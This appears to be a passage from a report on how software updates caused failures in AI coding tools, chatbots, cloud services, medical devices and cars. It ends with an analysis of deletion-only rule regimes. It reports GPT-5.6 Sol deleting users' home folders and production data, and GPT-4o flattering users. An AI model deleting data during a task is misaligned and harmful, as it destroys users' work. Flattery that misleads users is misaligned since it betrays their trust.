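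Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so OpenAI stopped using it. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in the code that keeps output in a required format made the model switch languages mid-sentence. The engineers also looked at compaction, in which the model summarizes a long conversation and continues from the summary. Results got worse with each compaction, and a growing share of sessions used it. Part of the decline may therefore have come from people using this new feature more, rather than from another update.

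The engineers also ruled out several possible causes. They reviewed more than 100 code changes to the interface between Codex and its models, and found that one had added two blank lines to each request, which did not affect performance. Neither web search nor two months of prompt edits had made results worse. They tested every version of the Codex program from 0.40 onward and found no regression.

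OpenAI's investigation missed a regression that Fitch, an outside developer, traces in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* to a security change that first reached users on 1 October 2025, in version 0.43. The change made programs that Codex started run with different settings from the user's own. These programs gave no obvious error message and fell back on other ways of working. The problem arose only in the released version of Codex on computers set up in certain ways, so standard tests could easily miss it. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, more than two months after the investigation, and a fix followed the next day.

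In May 2026, OpenAI's head of Codex, Thibault Sottiaux, acknowledged that two bugs had made GPT-5.5 worse in Codex for 48 hours, according to *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J, 2026). In July, three developers reported that a new OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted their files or live data. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) notes that OpenAI had documented related behavior in tests before the release.

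Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that the model tried to change HOME, the setting that holds the location of a user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder, but made a mistake and deleted the personal folder instead. This mostly happened to people who had given Codex full access to their computers and turned off its protections. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* mentions that developers also reported losing production databases, which Sottiaux's explanation accounts for less well than the lost files. Showing that the upgrade made deletions more common would require comparing the old and new models on the same work with the same access.

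### How the cases compare

The table covers the nine updates that the three companies explained between May 2025 and April 2026. The times run from release to the first full fix or rollback.

| Update | Purpose | Checks before release | Who was exposed | Time live | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o retraining, April 2025 | Better use of feedback, memory and new data | Good results, but some testers uneasy | ChatGPT users with GPT-4o | 5 days | Prompt edit, then rollback |
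| Grok prompt edit, May 2025 | A set answer on a political topic | Editor bypassed review | Readers on X | About a day | Removal of the edit |
| Grok code update, July 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Readers on X | 16 hours | Removal of the old instructions |
| Claude routing error, August 2025 | Not stated | Missed the fault | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% | 30 days, longer on some platforms | Corrected routing |
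| Claude server misconfiguration, August 2025 | Faster responses | Missed the fault | Some Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 requests | 3 to 8 days | Rollback |
| Claude token-selection rewrite, August 2025 | Bug fix | Missed the fault | Haiku 3.5, probably some Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 requests | 9 to 17 days | Rollback and a different method |
| Claude Code reasoning effort, March 2026 | Shorter waits | Showed slightly worse results | Users who kept the default | 34 days | Return to the old default |
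| Claude Code reasoning removal, March 2026 | Cheaper return to old sessions | Missed the fault | Sessions idle for over an hour | 15 days | Bug fix |
| Claude Code length limit, April 2026 | Shorter answers | Found no regression | Users of three models | 4 days | Removal of the line |

Only the token-selection rewrite was a bug fix in the narrow sense, though developers also lowered the reasoning effort in response to a complaint. At least three of the nine updates were meant to make the service faster or cheaper. Such changes are risky because developers expect them to have little or no effect on the answers and are likely to check speed and cost most closely.

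Only one case involved retraining, but that is weak evidence that retraining is safer. When a new model does worse on some tasks, a company can present the decline as a tradeoff for improvement elsewhere. Xu and Wu found reliable regressions in every OpenAI upgrade they tested, and none of those regressions appears in the table.

The checks failed for different reasons. The caching bug appeared only in idle sessions, which the tests didn't include. Catching the problem with the length limit required a broader or more sensitive test. With GPT-4o, the behavior that was causing harm scored well in the A/B test. More tests of the same kind would have helped with the length limit, but probably not with the other two.

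Failures that produce error messages are much easier to catch. When Claude lost its earlier reasoning, the servers still recorded every request as successful. On 9 July 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released a faulty code change that made requests to one of its models fail. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) reports that the episode lasted 55 minutes. It was short because monitoring software can count failed requests and engineers knew what to undo.

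### How often users noticed first

User complaints started the investigations behind all six of Anthropic's cases and the Codex investigation, although engineers then found some of the individual causes themselves. OpenAI identified the GPT-4o problem from user feedback and internal signals. People on X were pointing out Grok's posts while xAI was still investigating them. No routine automatic test raised the alarm in any of the nine cases.

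Users have some advantages over a company's staff as testers. There are far more of them, and they may work in ways that staff don't, such as leaving a session open for days. Staff may also have a different version of the product. During its Codex investigation, OpenAI moved all its employees onto the setup that customers use. It also removed more than 60 internal switches that could make Codex behave differently for different users. Anthropic promised in its 2026 report to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code and to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's prompt.

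User complaints are slow and unreliable evidence that an update has made a product worse. They rise when a product becomes popular or when other people are complaining, and users can be wrong about the cause. Complaints also depend on somebody reading the output. InfoQ quotes a user who pointed out that when Claude Code runs automatically as part of a longer process, a drop in quality may not show until three tasks later.

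Companies stopped offensive or bizarre output soonest. xAI dealt with each Grok incident in about a day, while Anthropic took a month or more to reverse the routing error and the lower reasoning effort. The length limit lasted four days, but that is a misleading comparison because Anthropic's engineers were already searching for causes when they released it.

### What a company's own account can establish

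The companies can establish what they changed and when, which outsiders usually can't. They can also run experiments to test whether a change caused a failure. Anthropic's engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the compiler bug, which is very strong evidence. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update is more tentative. The company called it an early assessment, wrote that each change "may have played a part", and didn't report retraining the model without the new reward to see whether the flattery disappeared.

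It is hard for a company to show that it has found every fault. Anthropic announced that it had resolved a bug that was still affecting Opus 3, and OpenAI worked on Codex for a week but missed the fault that Fitch found. InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that instructions to be brief remained in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user wrote a script to counteract them and got better results. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script also told Claude to check its sources, which could have improved the results on its own.

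Readers also cannot check a company's motives. Anthropic said it removed old reasoning to reduce delay and cost for users. One commenter suspected that the company mainly wanted to spend less on idle sessions. Both could be true, and the bug would have been the same either way.

None of the companies measured the harm. OpenAI doesn't know how many people quit a job or stopped taking a medicine because ChatGPT praised the idea, and Anthropic gave no estimate of how much faulty code its customers accepted. The nine cases also can't show how often updates cause failures, because companies rarely write long reports about updates that went well, faults they caught before release, or failures that nobody complained about.

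## What share of recorded failures follow a change?

Companies publish long reports on only a few of their failures but keep internal records of many more. Researchers have sorted several collections of these records, and of regulators' files on product recalls, by cause. The share of failures linked to a change ranges from about 1% to 79%, mostly because the researchers sorted by different criteria. None of the collections counts the changes that went well, so none can show how likely a particular update is to cause a failure.

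### Incidents in Microsoft's AI services

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, and its engineers keep a record of every incident. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined these records from June 2020 to February 2024. Hundreds of thousands of them involved generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. To study causes, the researchers selected severe incidents for which the engineers had written a detailed explanation, and gave each one a single label:

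| Cause | Share of severe incidents | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Worn-out chips, network and storage failures |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Wrong settings (13.1%), configuration updates (6.4%), missing or too rigid settings (5.0%) |
| Code bugs | 21.5% | Poor checks on data, badly handled errors, faults that span several systems |
| Customers' use | 14.1% | Queries that overload the service |
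| Operators' errors | 12.7% | Expired passwords, wrong versions of components |

Only "configuration update" names a change. It covers cases such as new settings in one part of the service that another part can't handle.

The remedies suggest a higher share. Engineers ended 15.2% of the incidents with a rollback. In 8.9% they went back to older code or an older outside library, and in 6.3% they restored old settings. If undoing a change restores the service, the change was probably the trigger, although a rollback usually restarts the software too, and a restart alone can clear some faults. The study doesn't show how many of the incidents attributed to configuration updates ended in a rollback, so those incidents and the rollbacks together make up between 15.2% and 21.6% of the severe incidents.

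The true share could be much higher, because failures under other labels may also have followed a change. In the study's example of a wrong setting, engineers set up far too few copies of a model during maintenance, which is a change to a running system. A code bug may have come from a recent release or been there from the start. If every configuration problem, code bug and operator error followed a change, and nothing else did, the share would be 58.7%. The published figures are therefore consistent with any share from about 15% to about 59%.

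People reported 38.3% of all generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of those in Microsoft's other cloud services. Automatic monitors detected the rest. Chen and colleagues point out that 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview, and that engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. Poor answers are harder for a monitor to count than failed requests, and they accounted for 10.7% of the severe incidents.

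Slow detection makes it harder to connect a failure with a change. Ben Sghaier and colleagues studied coding agents, the most frequently updated of which had 18 releases a week. If a user of an agent updated that often reports a problem a week after it starts, the engineers have about 18 releases to consider.

Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, also used Microsoft's records, studying all 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 in a service that runs finished models for customers. They attributed 94 incidents (60%) to the inference engine, the program that loads a model and computes its answers. In most of these, requests took too long or the engine ran out of memory or other resources. They attributed 31 incidents (20%) to infrastructure, 25 (16%) to model configuration and 6 (4%) to operations.

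Only two of the 156 incidents, about 1%, have a label that mentions a release. Both were operational failures during "rollout windows", when engineers release a new version. But about 20 other incidents involved wrong or missing headers, the information attached to a request that tells the system how to handle it. The study recommends automatic header checks to reduce errors during rollouts, so at least some of these 20 must have followed a release. About eight more came from faulty templates for setting up models on the servers. Counting all of these incidents as following a change would raise the share from 1% to 19%.

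The labeling rule also tends to undercount failures caused by changes. When an incident had several causes, the researchers labeled it with the one that appeared first in the engineers' summary. For example, if a new release used more memory than the old one, but the engineers first wrote that the engine had run out of memory, the incident would count as an engine failure and the release would not appear in the statistics.

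The study also found that 28% of incidents needed a hotfix, which is an urgent repair to code or settings. This figure doesn't measure how many incidents were caused by changes, because engineers may need a hotfix for code that nobody has touched in a year. In 48% of incidents, engineers made no repair and watched until the service recovered.

All 156 incidents came with an error code, which a server returns when it fails to complete a request. The collection therefore probably leaves out silent failures like those in Claude Code. Updates caused most of the known silent failures, so leaving them out could make the share of incidents that followed a change look too low.

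### Outages at other online services

Studies of ordinary cloud services have the same difficulty with labels, but some give more detail about triggers. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) covers 597 outages between 2009 and 2015 at 32 popular services, including Gmail, Netflix and Facebook, found by searching news stories and companies' own reports. The most common known cause, with 54 outages, was "upgrade", a tag that included both hardware upgrades and software updates.

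Those 54 outages are 9% of all 597 outages, but 355 of the 597 had no published cause. They are 22% of the 242 outages with a known cause. The paper gives 16%, which is their share of all cause tags, because an outage could have more than one tag.

Allowing several tags preserves information that a single label would lose. In a 2014 Microsoft Azure outage, an operator made a mistake during an update and changed settings across the whole system, which exposed bugs in the storage servers. Gunawi and colleagues tagged this outage as an upgrade, a configuration problem, a human error and a bug. A researcher who had to choose one label could have picked any of the four, and only "upgrade" clearly indicates an update.

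Their data also show that counting rollbacks misses many updates. Public reports described the fix for 27 of the 54 upgrade outages, and only 10 of those fixes included a rollback. In the other 17 cases, engineers repaired the new software, restored lost data or added machines. If the same proportion held for Microsoft's AI services, the 15.2% of incidents that ended in a rollback would imply that about 41% followed an update. Nobody has shown that it holds, and the outages are a decade older, but 15.2% is more likely to underestimate the share of incidents that followed an update than to overestimate it.

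The most widely quoted figure comes from Google. Google's *Introduction* to its book on site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. It gives no data or method. An appendix to a later Google book, Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, has figures that support it. Google's engineers write a report called a postmortem after each significant failure, using a standard form that asks for the trigger and the root cause separately. The company sorted a sample of thousands of these reports from 2010 to 2017:

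| Trigger | Share | | Root cause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a new program | 37% | | Software | 41.35% |
| Release of new settings | 31% | | Failure in the development process | 20.23% |
| Change in users' behavior | 9% | | Complex system behavior | 16.90% |
| Data processing pipeline | 6% | | Poor planning of a release | 6.74% |
| Change by a service provider | 5% | | Network failure | 2.75% |

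The triggers in the first two rows add up to 68%. Three rarer triggers, including hardware at 2%, bring the total to 100%. Google calls these eight the "top" triggers, so the percentages may leave out outages with unusual triggers. If so, the true share for releases would be a little lower.

A reader who saw only the root causes could conclude that fewer than one outage in ten had much to do with a release, because the only root cause that clearly refers to releases is poor planning, at 6.74%. The real figure was about ten times as high. Both Microsoft studies published root causes but no triggers.

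The share also depends on what counts as a change. The *Introduction* at one point includes a new type of user traffic among the changes that cause outages. Adding changes in users' behavior would raise the share from 68% to 77%. The narrower figure is more useful for deciding how to manage updates, because engineers can delay a release but can't control how users behave during an event like the World Cup.

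*Incidents*, an engineer's analysis that sorts failures by trigger, reports a lower figure. Changes were the most common trigger but accounted for only about a third of the harm to customers. A share of harm gives more weight to long or widespread failures, so it could differ from a simple count even if both analyses covered the same incidents.

Public records are also biased by what companies choose to disclose. *Empirical Characterization of User Reports about Cloud Failures* (2021) describes evidence that cloud companies don't report every failure, and report some only after the press has noticed. A company may also prefer to blame an outage on a broken cable rather than on its own update. Google's internal reports avoid much of this problem, which may be one reason for the gap between its 68% and the 22% in Gunawi and colleagues' public data. Another reason is that Gunawi and colleagues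 tagged a cause only when a report stated it explicitly.

### Recalls of medical devices

*Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) points out that no public body examines cloud service failures the way safety regulators examine car failures. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices, and its files contain the strongest evidence that changes cause a large share of software failures.

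The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), a guide for manufacturers, summarizes the agency's analysis of 3,140 recalls between 1992 and 1998. Software failures caused 242 of them (7.7%). In 192 of those (79%), a software change made after the device first went on sale had introduced the defect.

The guide doesn't explain how the agency identified these changes, and the recalls are more than 25 years old. A high share is still plausible, because a manufacturer launches a device once but may revise its software for many years, and may test a small revision less thoroughly than the original product.

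*Lessons from 342 Medical Device Failures*, another study of the FDA's files, seems at first to contradict this. Wallace and Kuhn examined software recalls from 1983 to 1997 for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and could identify the type of fault in 342 cases. Only 6% fell in their category "change impact", while 43% were errors in logic and 24% errors in calculation.

The two studies must have covered many of the same recalls. Wallace and Kuhn's figures imply about 218 software recalls from 1992 onward, and the FDA counted 242 over a period that ended a year later. Wallace and Kuhn's 6% is not evidence against the FDA's 79%, because the FDA looked at when a defect entered the software, while Wallace and Kuhn looked at what kind of mistake it was. Many defects can be described both ways. For example, Wallace and Kuhn classified an "incorrect change to counting" as a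 calculation fault because the mistake was in the counting. They reserved "change impact" for changes that caused trouble elsewhere in the software.

Newer studies cover devices that use AI, such as programs that look for tumors in scans. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) covers 162 recalls and uses the causes recorded in the FDA's database. The most common cause was "software design", with 68 recalls (42%). "Software design change" accounted for four recalls and "software change control" for three, together 4.3% of the total.

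For recalls of all software-related devices, the same two labels make up 2.9%. The difference could easily be due to chance, since it rests on seven recalls. The paper concludes that software changes contribute substantially to recalls of AI devices, but seven out of 162 is weak support for that. It is also an unreliable estimate of the real share, because the manufacturer normally determines the cause and can reasonably describe a badly designed update as a "software design" problem. Another 37 recalls (23%) were still under investigation.

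The share of AI device recalls attributed to software depends on who classifies them. Chen, Teng and colleagues found software causes in 46% of recalls. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 113 recalls of 40 AI devices and attributed 75.2% to software. Given this gap, researchers are unlikely to agree on which recalls involved an update.

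A fault in the original product should tend to appear early, so the timing of recalls might seem to offer a way to identify such faults without relying on the labels. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that recalls were concentrated soon after FDA clearance. According to MedTech Dive, about 43% happened within a year. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. The median time from authorization to recall was 458 days.

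But a company can release several updates in 458 days, and a fault can lie dormant for longer than that before an input triggers it. Telling whether a failure came from an update or a dormant fault would require knowing which software version each hospital was running and when the fault entered the software. Ren and colleagues considered many features of each device, including its medical specialty, its clinical evidence and the kinds of problem users had reported, but their list of variables doesn't include software versions or updates. They also sorted reported problems by the top level of an international coding system, which puts nearly all software problems in one category.

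### Recalls of cars

Recall filings with NHTSA can be much more informative about updates, because a manufacturer has to describe how it discovered the defect and which vehicles have it. If the defect is in software, the filing often identifies the version.

In October 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after an update to the test version of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving. Tesla began sending out the update on 23 October, and by the next day drivers were reporting false warnings of a collision ahead. Some cars braked when nothing was in the way. In its filing, Tesla attributed this to a break in communication between two chips in the car's computer, which could make the software misjudge the speed of other vehicles. The company returned cars to the earlier version within hours and then sent out a corrected one. It knew of no crashes or injuries.

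The link to the update is strong in this case because the false warnings started almost as soon as drivers had the new version, and Tesla could identify the affected cars by the software they were running.

Waymo's 2025 recall over school buses also followed an update. The update clearly triggered the failure, but it may not have contained the whole fault, because the wrong decision came from an older feature. A researcher who classifies failures by their trigger would count this recall as following a change, but one who classifies them by where the defect was might not.

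Other software recalls have no known connection to an update. Two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup truck in 2023 because their software wrongly predicted how the towed vehicle would move, and nothing in Waymo's account suggests that a recent release had introduced the error.

These examples show that updates can lead to recalls, but not how often. To calculate a share, researchers would have to read the history of every software recall and decide whether the fault was in the original version. Searching the filings for the word "update" would badly inflate the figure, because manufacturers usually repair faulty software with an update, whatever caused the fault.

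### Why the shares can't be compared directly

The main figures all describe failures and changes, but each answers a different question:

| Source | Failures | What counted as a link to a change | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Severe AI incidents at Microsoft | Engineers ended the incident with a rollback | 15.2% |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Severe incidents in running AI models | The label mentions a rollout | About 1% |
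| Gunawi and colleagues | Public outages with a known cause | A report mentions a hardware or software upgrade | 22% |
| Google | Outages with a postmortem | A release triggered the outage | 68% |
| FDA | Software recalls of medical devices | A later change introduced the defect | 79% |
| Wallace and Kuhn | Software recalls of medical devices | A change caused trouble elsewhere in the software | 6% |
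| Chen, Teng and colleagues | Recalls of AI medical devices | The recorded cause mentions a software change | 4.3% |

The highest shares come from the two sources that looked specifically for changes, Google and the FDA, and the lowest from studies that labeled failures by the type or location of the fault. This suggests that the low figures mostly result from the labels. Changes probably trigger or introduce a large share of software failures, perhaps more than half at companies that release often, though the direct evidence for that comes from ordinary software, not AI services.

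Google counted changes that triggered failures, while the FDA counted changes that introduced faults. For example, a change in database permissions triggered Cloudflare's 2025 outage, so the outage would count toward Google's 68%. But the faulty query was already there, so under the FDA's approach an investigator would have to find out whether it was in the original system or came from an earlier update.

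### The missing number of changes

A high share of failures after changes doesn't show that each change is risky. For example, one company might update its customer-service chatbot 500 times a year, with five updates causing a failure, while another makes 20 updates, with two causing a failure. If each chatbot also fails three times a year for other reasons, such as a power cut, updates cause 63% of failures at the first company and 40% at the second. Yet the risk per update is 1% at the first and 10% at the second.

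Updates cause five of the eight failures (63%) at the first company and two of the five (40%) at the second. But each update has a 1% chance of causing a failure at the first company, compared with 10% at the second. A manager who compared only the shares would wrongly think that the first company was more careless with its updates.

The share can also rise when a company prevents more failures from other causes, even if nothing about its updates has changed. If the first company buys backup power and prevents two of its three other failures, updates will account for five of the remaining six, or 83%. A similar effect may explain part of Google's figure. Google has long used spare machines to keep a broken one from interrupting a service, and hardware triggered only 2% of its outages.

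The FDA's 192 recalls have the same problem. The guide doesn't give the number of software changes manufacturers made in those seven years, so the share that led to a recall is unknown. It would be nearly one in ten if they made 2,000 changes, but fewer than one in a thousand if they made 200,000. The guide also doesn't give the number of new devices that went on sale, so it can't show whether changing a device's software was riskier than launching a new device.

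Incidents in Microsoft's AI services rose nearly tenfold between the GPT-3.5 period and the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to the models' popularity. More customers, more machines and more releases would all increase the number of incidents, and company policy kept the researchers from publishing the raw counts. The rise therefore doesn't show whether updates became more or less dangerous.

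Frequent releases also make coincidences more likely. If releases happen at random times at an average rate of λ a day, the chance that at least one took place in the 24 hours before any given moment is

p = 1 − e^(−λ)

Among the five coding agents in Ben Sghaier and colleagues' study, p ranges from about 19% for the agent with the fewest releases (1.5 a week) to about 92% for the one with the most (18 a week). Even if releases never caused failures, about 92% of the latter agent's failures would therefore come within a day after a release.

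To correct for this, an analyst can compare how often failures begin in the day after a release with how often they begin at other times. If s is the share of failures that begin within a day of a release, the ratio of the two rates is

ratio = [s / (1 − s)] / [p / (1 − p)]

Suppose s is 70%. For the product with 1.5 releases a week, failures are about ten times as frequent in the day after a release as at other times, which is strong evidence that releases are causing them. For the product with 18 releases a week, failures are about a fifth as frequent in the day after a release as at other times. A ratio that low would suggest another influence, such as engineers holding back releases at busy times, when the service was already likely to fail.

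The formula would miss failures that are slow to appear, such as those caused by a dormant fault or by a caching bug that users took weeks to notice. Google's 68% doesn't depend on how quickly failures appeared, because its engineers investigated each outage and recorded what triggered it.

### Records that would give a failure rate per change

The rate itself is simple to define:

failure rate per change = changes that caused a failure / all changes

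The numerator needs failure records with separate fields for the trigger and the underlying fault, as in Google's postmortems. Each record should also identify the version of the model, harness, prompt and settings in use at the time. A release that causes three incidents should count only once; otherwise the rate could exceed 100%.

To calculate how often a change is followed by a failure, a company needs a dated list of all its changes, including the harmless ones. If it rents its model, it also needs a list of the provider's changes, and most providers don't publish a full one. Ranganathan and colleagues used the deployment schedule when they compiled their data, so Microsoft probably has much of what it would need to calculate this rate for its own service. They report the 156 incidents but not the number of deployments in those three months.

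A company also has to decide what counts as one change. Google's *Introduction* describes how, when the operations team introduces launch reviews, developers make fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates", which are smaller or less conspicuous ways of changing the product. If a team splits each release into ten parts and has the same number of failures, its failure rate per change falls by 90%, but its users are no better off. Reporting failures per month alongside the rate would show that the number of failures hadn't changed.

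Any comparison must also track each change for the same length of time, because last year's updates have had longer to cause failures than last week's. The studies of code changes by people and AI agents meet some of these requirements, with a known number of changes and, in the best case, a 30-day limit. But they count later bug fixes, many of which repair faults that never affected a user.

A rate that counts all failures equally can mislead. An update that makes a chatbot's answers slightly too long for four days and one that makes a self-driving taxi pass a stopped school bus would each count as one failure. Recording how many people each failure affected, for how long and how badly would let a company see whether its riskiest changes are also its most common.

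## Does allowing only the deletion of rules make updates safe?

A company that can't measure how often its updates cause failures can still try to rule out some failures by adopting a restricted modification regime, which limits the kinds of change anyone may make. One of the simplest is a deletion-only regime, in which developers may remove rules but not add or edit them. It suits systems that use explicit rules to make decisions, such as whether to approve a refund or grant access. The restriction is meant to ensure that an update never lets the system do something it couldn't do before. A short proof shows that this holds for some rule sets, but in others, removing a rule makes the system approve requests it used to refuse.

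### Why removing a rule can be safe

Suppose a shop approves refunds automatically, using two rules:

- Approve a request if it has a receipt.
- Approve a request if it comes from a loyal customer.

Of 1,000 refund requests in a month, 700 have a receipt and 200 come from loyal customers, including 120 that also have a receipt. The system approves requests that meet either condition, for a total of 780. If a developer deletes the loyalty rule, it approves only the 700 with receipts. Eighty loyal customers lose their refunds, but the system still refuses every request it refused before.

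The same is true of any rule set whose conditions contain no negation, such as "not" or "unless". Each rule then has the form "if b₁, b₂, … and bₘ are true, conclude a", and a fact is simply a rule with no conditions. Li, Winsborough and Mitchell, in *Beyond Proof-of-compliance*, use a standard method of finding everything that follows from such rules. It starts with an empty set of conclusions, S₀, and repeatedly applies every rule to the conclusions reached so far:

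Sᵢ₊₁ = every a that is the conclusion of some rule whose conditions are all in Sᵢ

If the number of possible conclusions is finite, the sets eventually stop growing, and the last one contains everything that follows from the rules.

Let S′ᵢ be the corresponding sets after somebody has deleted some of the rules. Deletion adds no conclusions if every S′ᵢ is contained in Sᵢ, which induction proves:

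- At the start, both sets are empty.
- Suppose S′ᵢ is contained in Sᵢ, and take any conclusion a in S′ᵢ₊₁. One of the remaining rules produced a from conditions in S′ᵢ. Those conditions are also in Sᵢ, and the full rule set contains the same rule, so a is in Sᵢ₊₁ as well.

A rule set is monotone if removing a rule can never produce a new conclusion. Etalle and Winsborough apply this to access policies in *Integrity Constraints in Trust Management*. Removing a statement from a monotone policy can't give access to anyone who didn't already have it. The guarantee covers every possible input, including those no tester thought of, and any number of deletions in any order.

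But the proof applies only when both rule sets are given the same facts. Approvals can still rise after a deletion if more customers start sending receipts. The proof also doesn't show that the remaining approvals are right. If the receipt rule accepts forged receipts, it will still accept them after other rules are deleted.

### How negation reverses the effect

Now suppose the shop approves every request that is not flagged. One rule flags requests from repeat claimants, and another flags requests for more than £500. In a month with 1,000 requests, 60 come from repeat claimants and 30 are for more than £500, and 10 requests are in both groups. The system flags 80 requests and approves 920. If a developer deletes the rule about repeat claimants, the system flags only 30 requests and approves 970, which is 50 more than before.

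The proof fails here because it assumes that any condition met under the smaller rule set was also met under the larger one. The system treats a request as "not flagged" when no rule flags it. After the deletion, 50 requests that used to be flagged meet this condition.

A second negation reverses the effect again. Suppose the shop flags repeat claimants unless they are exempt, and another rule exempts business customers. Deleting that rule makes the system flag more requests and approve fewer.

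In general, the effect of deleting a rule depends on whether the number of negations between the rule and the conclusion is odd or even. If it is even (including zero), deletion can't create new cases of the conclusion. If it is odd, deletion can create new cases but can't remove old ones. If a rule affects the conclusion by several routes, some with an odd number of negations and others with an even number, deleting it may create new cases, remove old ones, or both.

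*On Signings and the Well-Founded Semantics* (Maher, 2021) formally defines these two kinds of dependence. The method draws an arrow from each conclusion to every condition in its rules, labelled +1 for an ordinary condition or −1 for a negated one. Multiplying the labels along a route gives +1 if the number of negations is even and −1 if it is odd. In the refund system, the arrows from "approve" to "flagged" and from "flagged" to "exempt" are both labelled −1, so approval depends on exemption with the sign (−1) × (−1) = +1. A computer can build this graph in time proportional to the size of the rule set, so the check is practical even for thousands of rules.

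The guarantee follows if no conclusion depends on its own negation, even indirectly. The rules then fall into layers that apply "not" only to conclusions from lower layers. If the set of conclusions with sign +1 can only shrink in the lower layers, and the set with sign −1 can only grow, the same is true of the next layer.

A sign of −1 indicates a possible problem, but the problem may not occur. For example, deleting the rule about repeat claimants would change nothing if every repeat claimant also asked for more than £500.

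Checking only for the word "not" misses some negations. Suppose the shop approves a request if the customer's claims this month add up to less than £200, and one rule counts delivery charges toward the total. Deleting that rule lowers the totals, so the system approves more requests. Conditions such as "fewer than three" or "in all other cases" can have the same effect.

### Deny rules and lists that stop at the first match

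Many permission systems combine allow rules with deny rules. An action goes ahead if at least one allow rule matches it and no deny rule does. Deleting an allow rule can only reduce the permitted actions, while deleting a deny rule can only increase them. For example, a coding agent may have permission to read everything in a project folder except a file of passwords. If someone deletes the deny rule for that file, the agent can read the passwords. A content filter may consist entirely of deny rules, and if updates can only delete rules, they can only make the filter let more through.

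Other systems go down a list of rules and apply the first one that matches:

1. Refuse requests for more than £500.
2. Give loyal customers store credit.
3. Give a cash refund for requests with a receipt.
4. Refuse everything else.

Every rule after the first has an unwritten condition that no earlier rule matched. If rule 1 is deleted, a £600 request with a receipt now gets cash. Deleting rule 2 takes away a benefit, but it also lets loyal customers with receipts fall through to rule 3 and get cash, which the system never gave them before.

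Even in the simplest refund system, developers can't know whether a deletion is safe until they decide which outcome they want to prevent. Deleting the loyalty rule created no new approvals but 80 new refusals. A shop worried about fraud may accept that. But if the same kind of system decided whether an insurer pays for urgent surgery, a wrong refusal could be much worse than a wrong approval.

### When the deleted rule was needed

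A faulty rule may still serve a purpose. Knauf, Philippow and colleagues (2002) assume in *System Refinement in Practice* that every rule in a system is there for a reason. They argue that developers can't simply remove a rule that turns out to be wrong, but have to find out what it was for and then replace or modify it.

In their method, the system and a panel of experts solve the same test cases, and the experts then rate all the solutions. A rule is "guilty" if the experts' best alternative was rated higher than the rule's answer on the cases that used it. If one alternative is best for all of those cases, it becomes the rule's new conclusion. Otherwise, the method groups the cases by their best answer and writes a separate rule for each group. If the old rule was right in some cases, a narrower version of it stays in the system.

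Suppose 20 test requests use the shop's receipt rule and the rule gets 16 of them right. Deleting it would prevent four wrong approvals but lose 16 correct ones. Knauf and colleagues would keep the rule for the 16 and write new rules for the other four. Their method deletes a rule only if it produces an intermediate conclusion that no other rule still uses, so the deletion doesn't change the system's answers.

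*Modifying is Better than Deleting*, by Governatori and Di Giusto, makes a similar argument using formal logic. In one example, one rule derives c from a and another derives c from b. Both a and b are true, but c is false. The usual methods delete both rules, because each leads to the false conclusion. Governatori and Di Giusto instead change them to "a without b implies c" and "b without a implies c". As long as the facts stay the same, the system can draw the same conclusions either way. But if a later turns out to be false, the system can still derive c from b with the modified rules, which it couldn't do if they had been deleted. This kind of repair adds exceptions to rules, which a deletion-only regime forbids.

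Deletion can also break a requirement that somebody keep access. Etalle and Winsborough describe a hazardous-materials database run by the US agency responsible for firearms and explosives. An emergency center requires all its trained response staff to have access to it. The rules that decide who has access contain no negation, so deleting one can't give access to anyone new. But deleting the statement that gives access to Rollins, one of the responders, would violate the requirement. The requirement is violated when a responder does *not* have access, so the requirement itself contains the negation.

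Some rules are needed because they hide a fault elsewhere, as the workaround in Claude's serving code hid a compiler bug.

### How disabling a test rule caused an outage

The proof concerns only the conclusions that follow from the rules. A real system also has software that reads the rules, applies them and collects the results, and that software may depend on a rule being there. Cloudflare, which had an outage on 18 November 2025, caused another on 5 December by turning off rules that had no effect on its customers.

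According to Cloudflare (2025), the trouble began with a security problem in React, a widely used set of tools for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall checks the content of each request for signs of an attack, holding up to 128 kilobytes of it in memory. Engineers began raising this limit to 1 megabyte to protect as many React users as possible.

They released this change gradually. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing new firewall rules couldn't handle the higher limit. Nobody needed the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off through a different system, which sends settings to every server within seconds.

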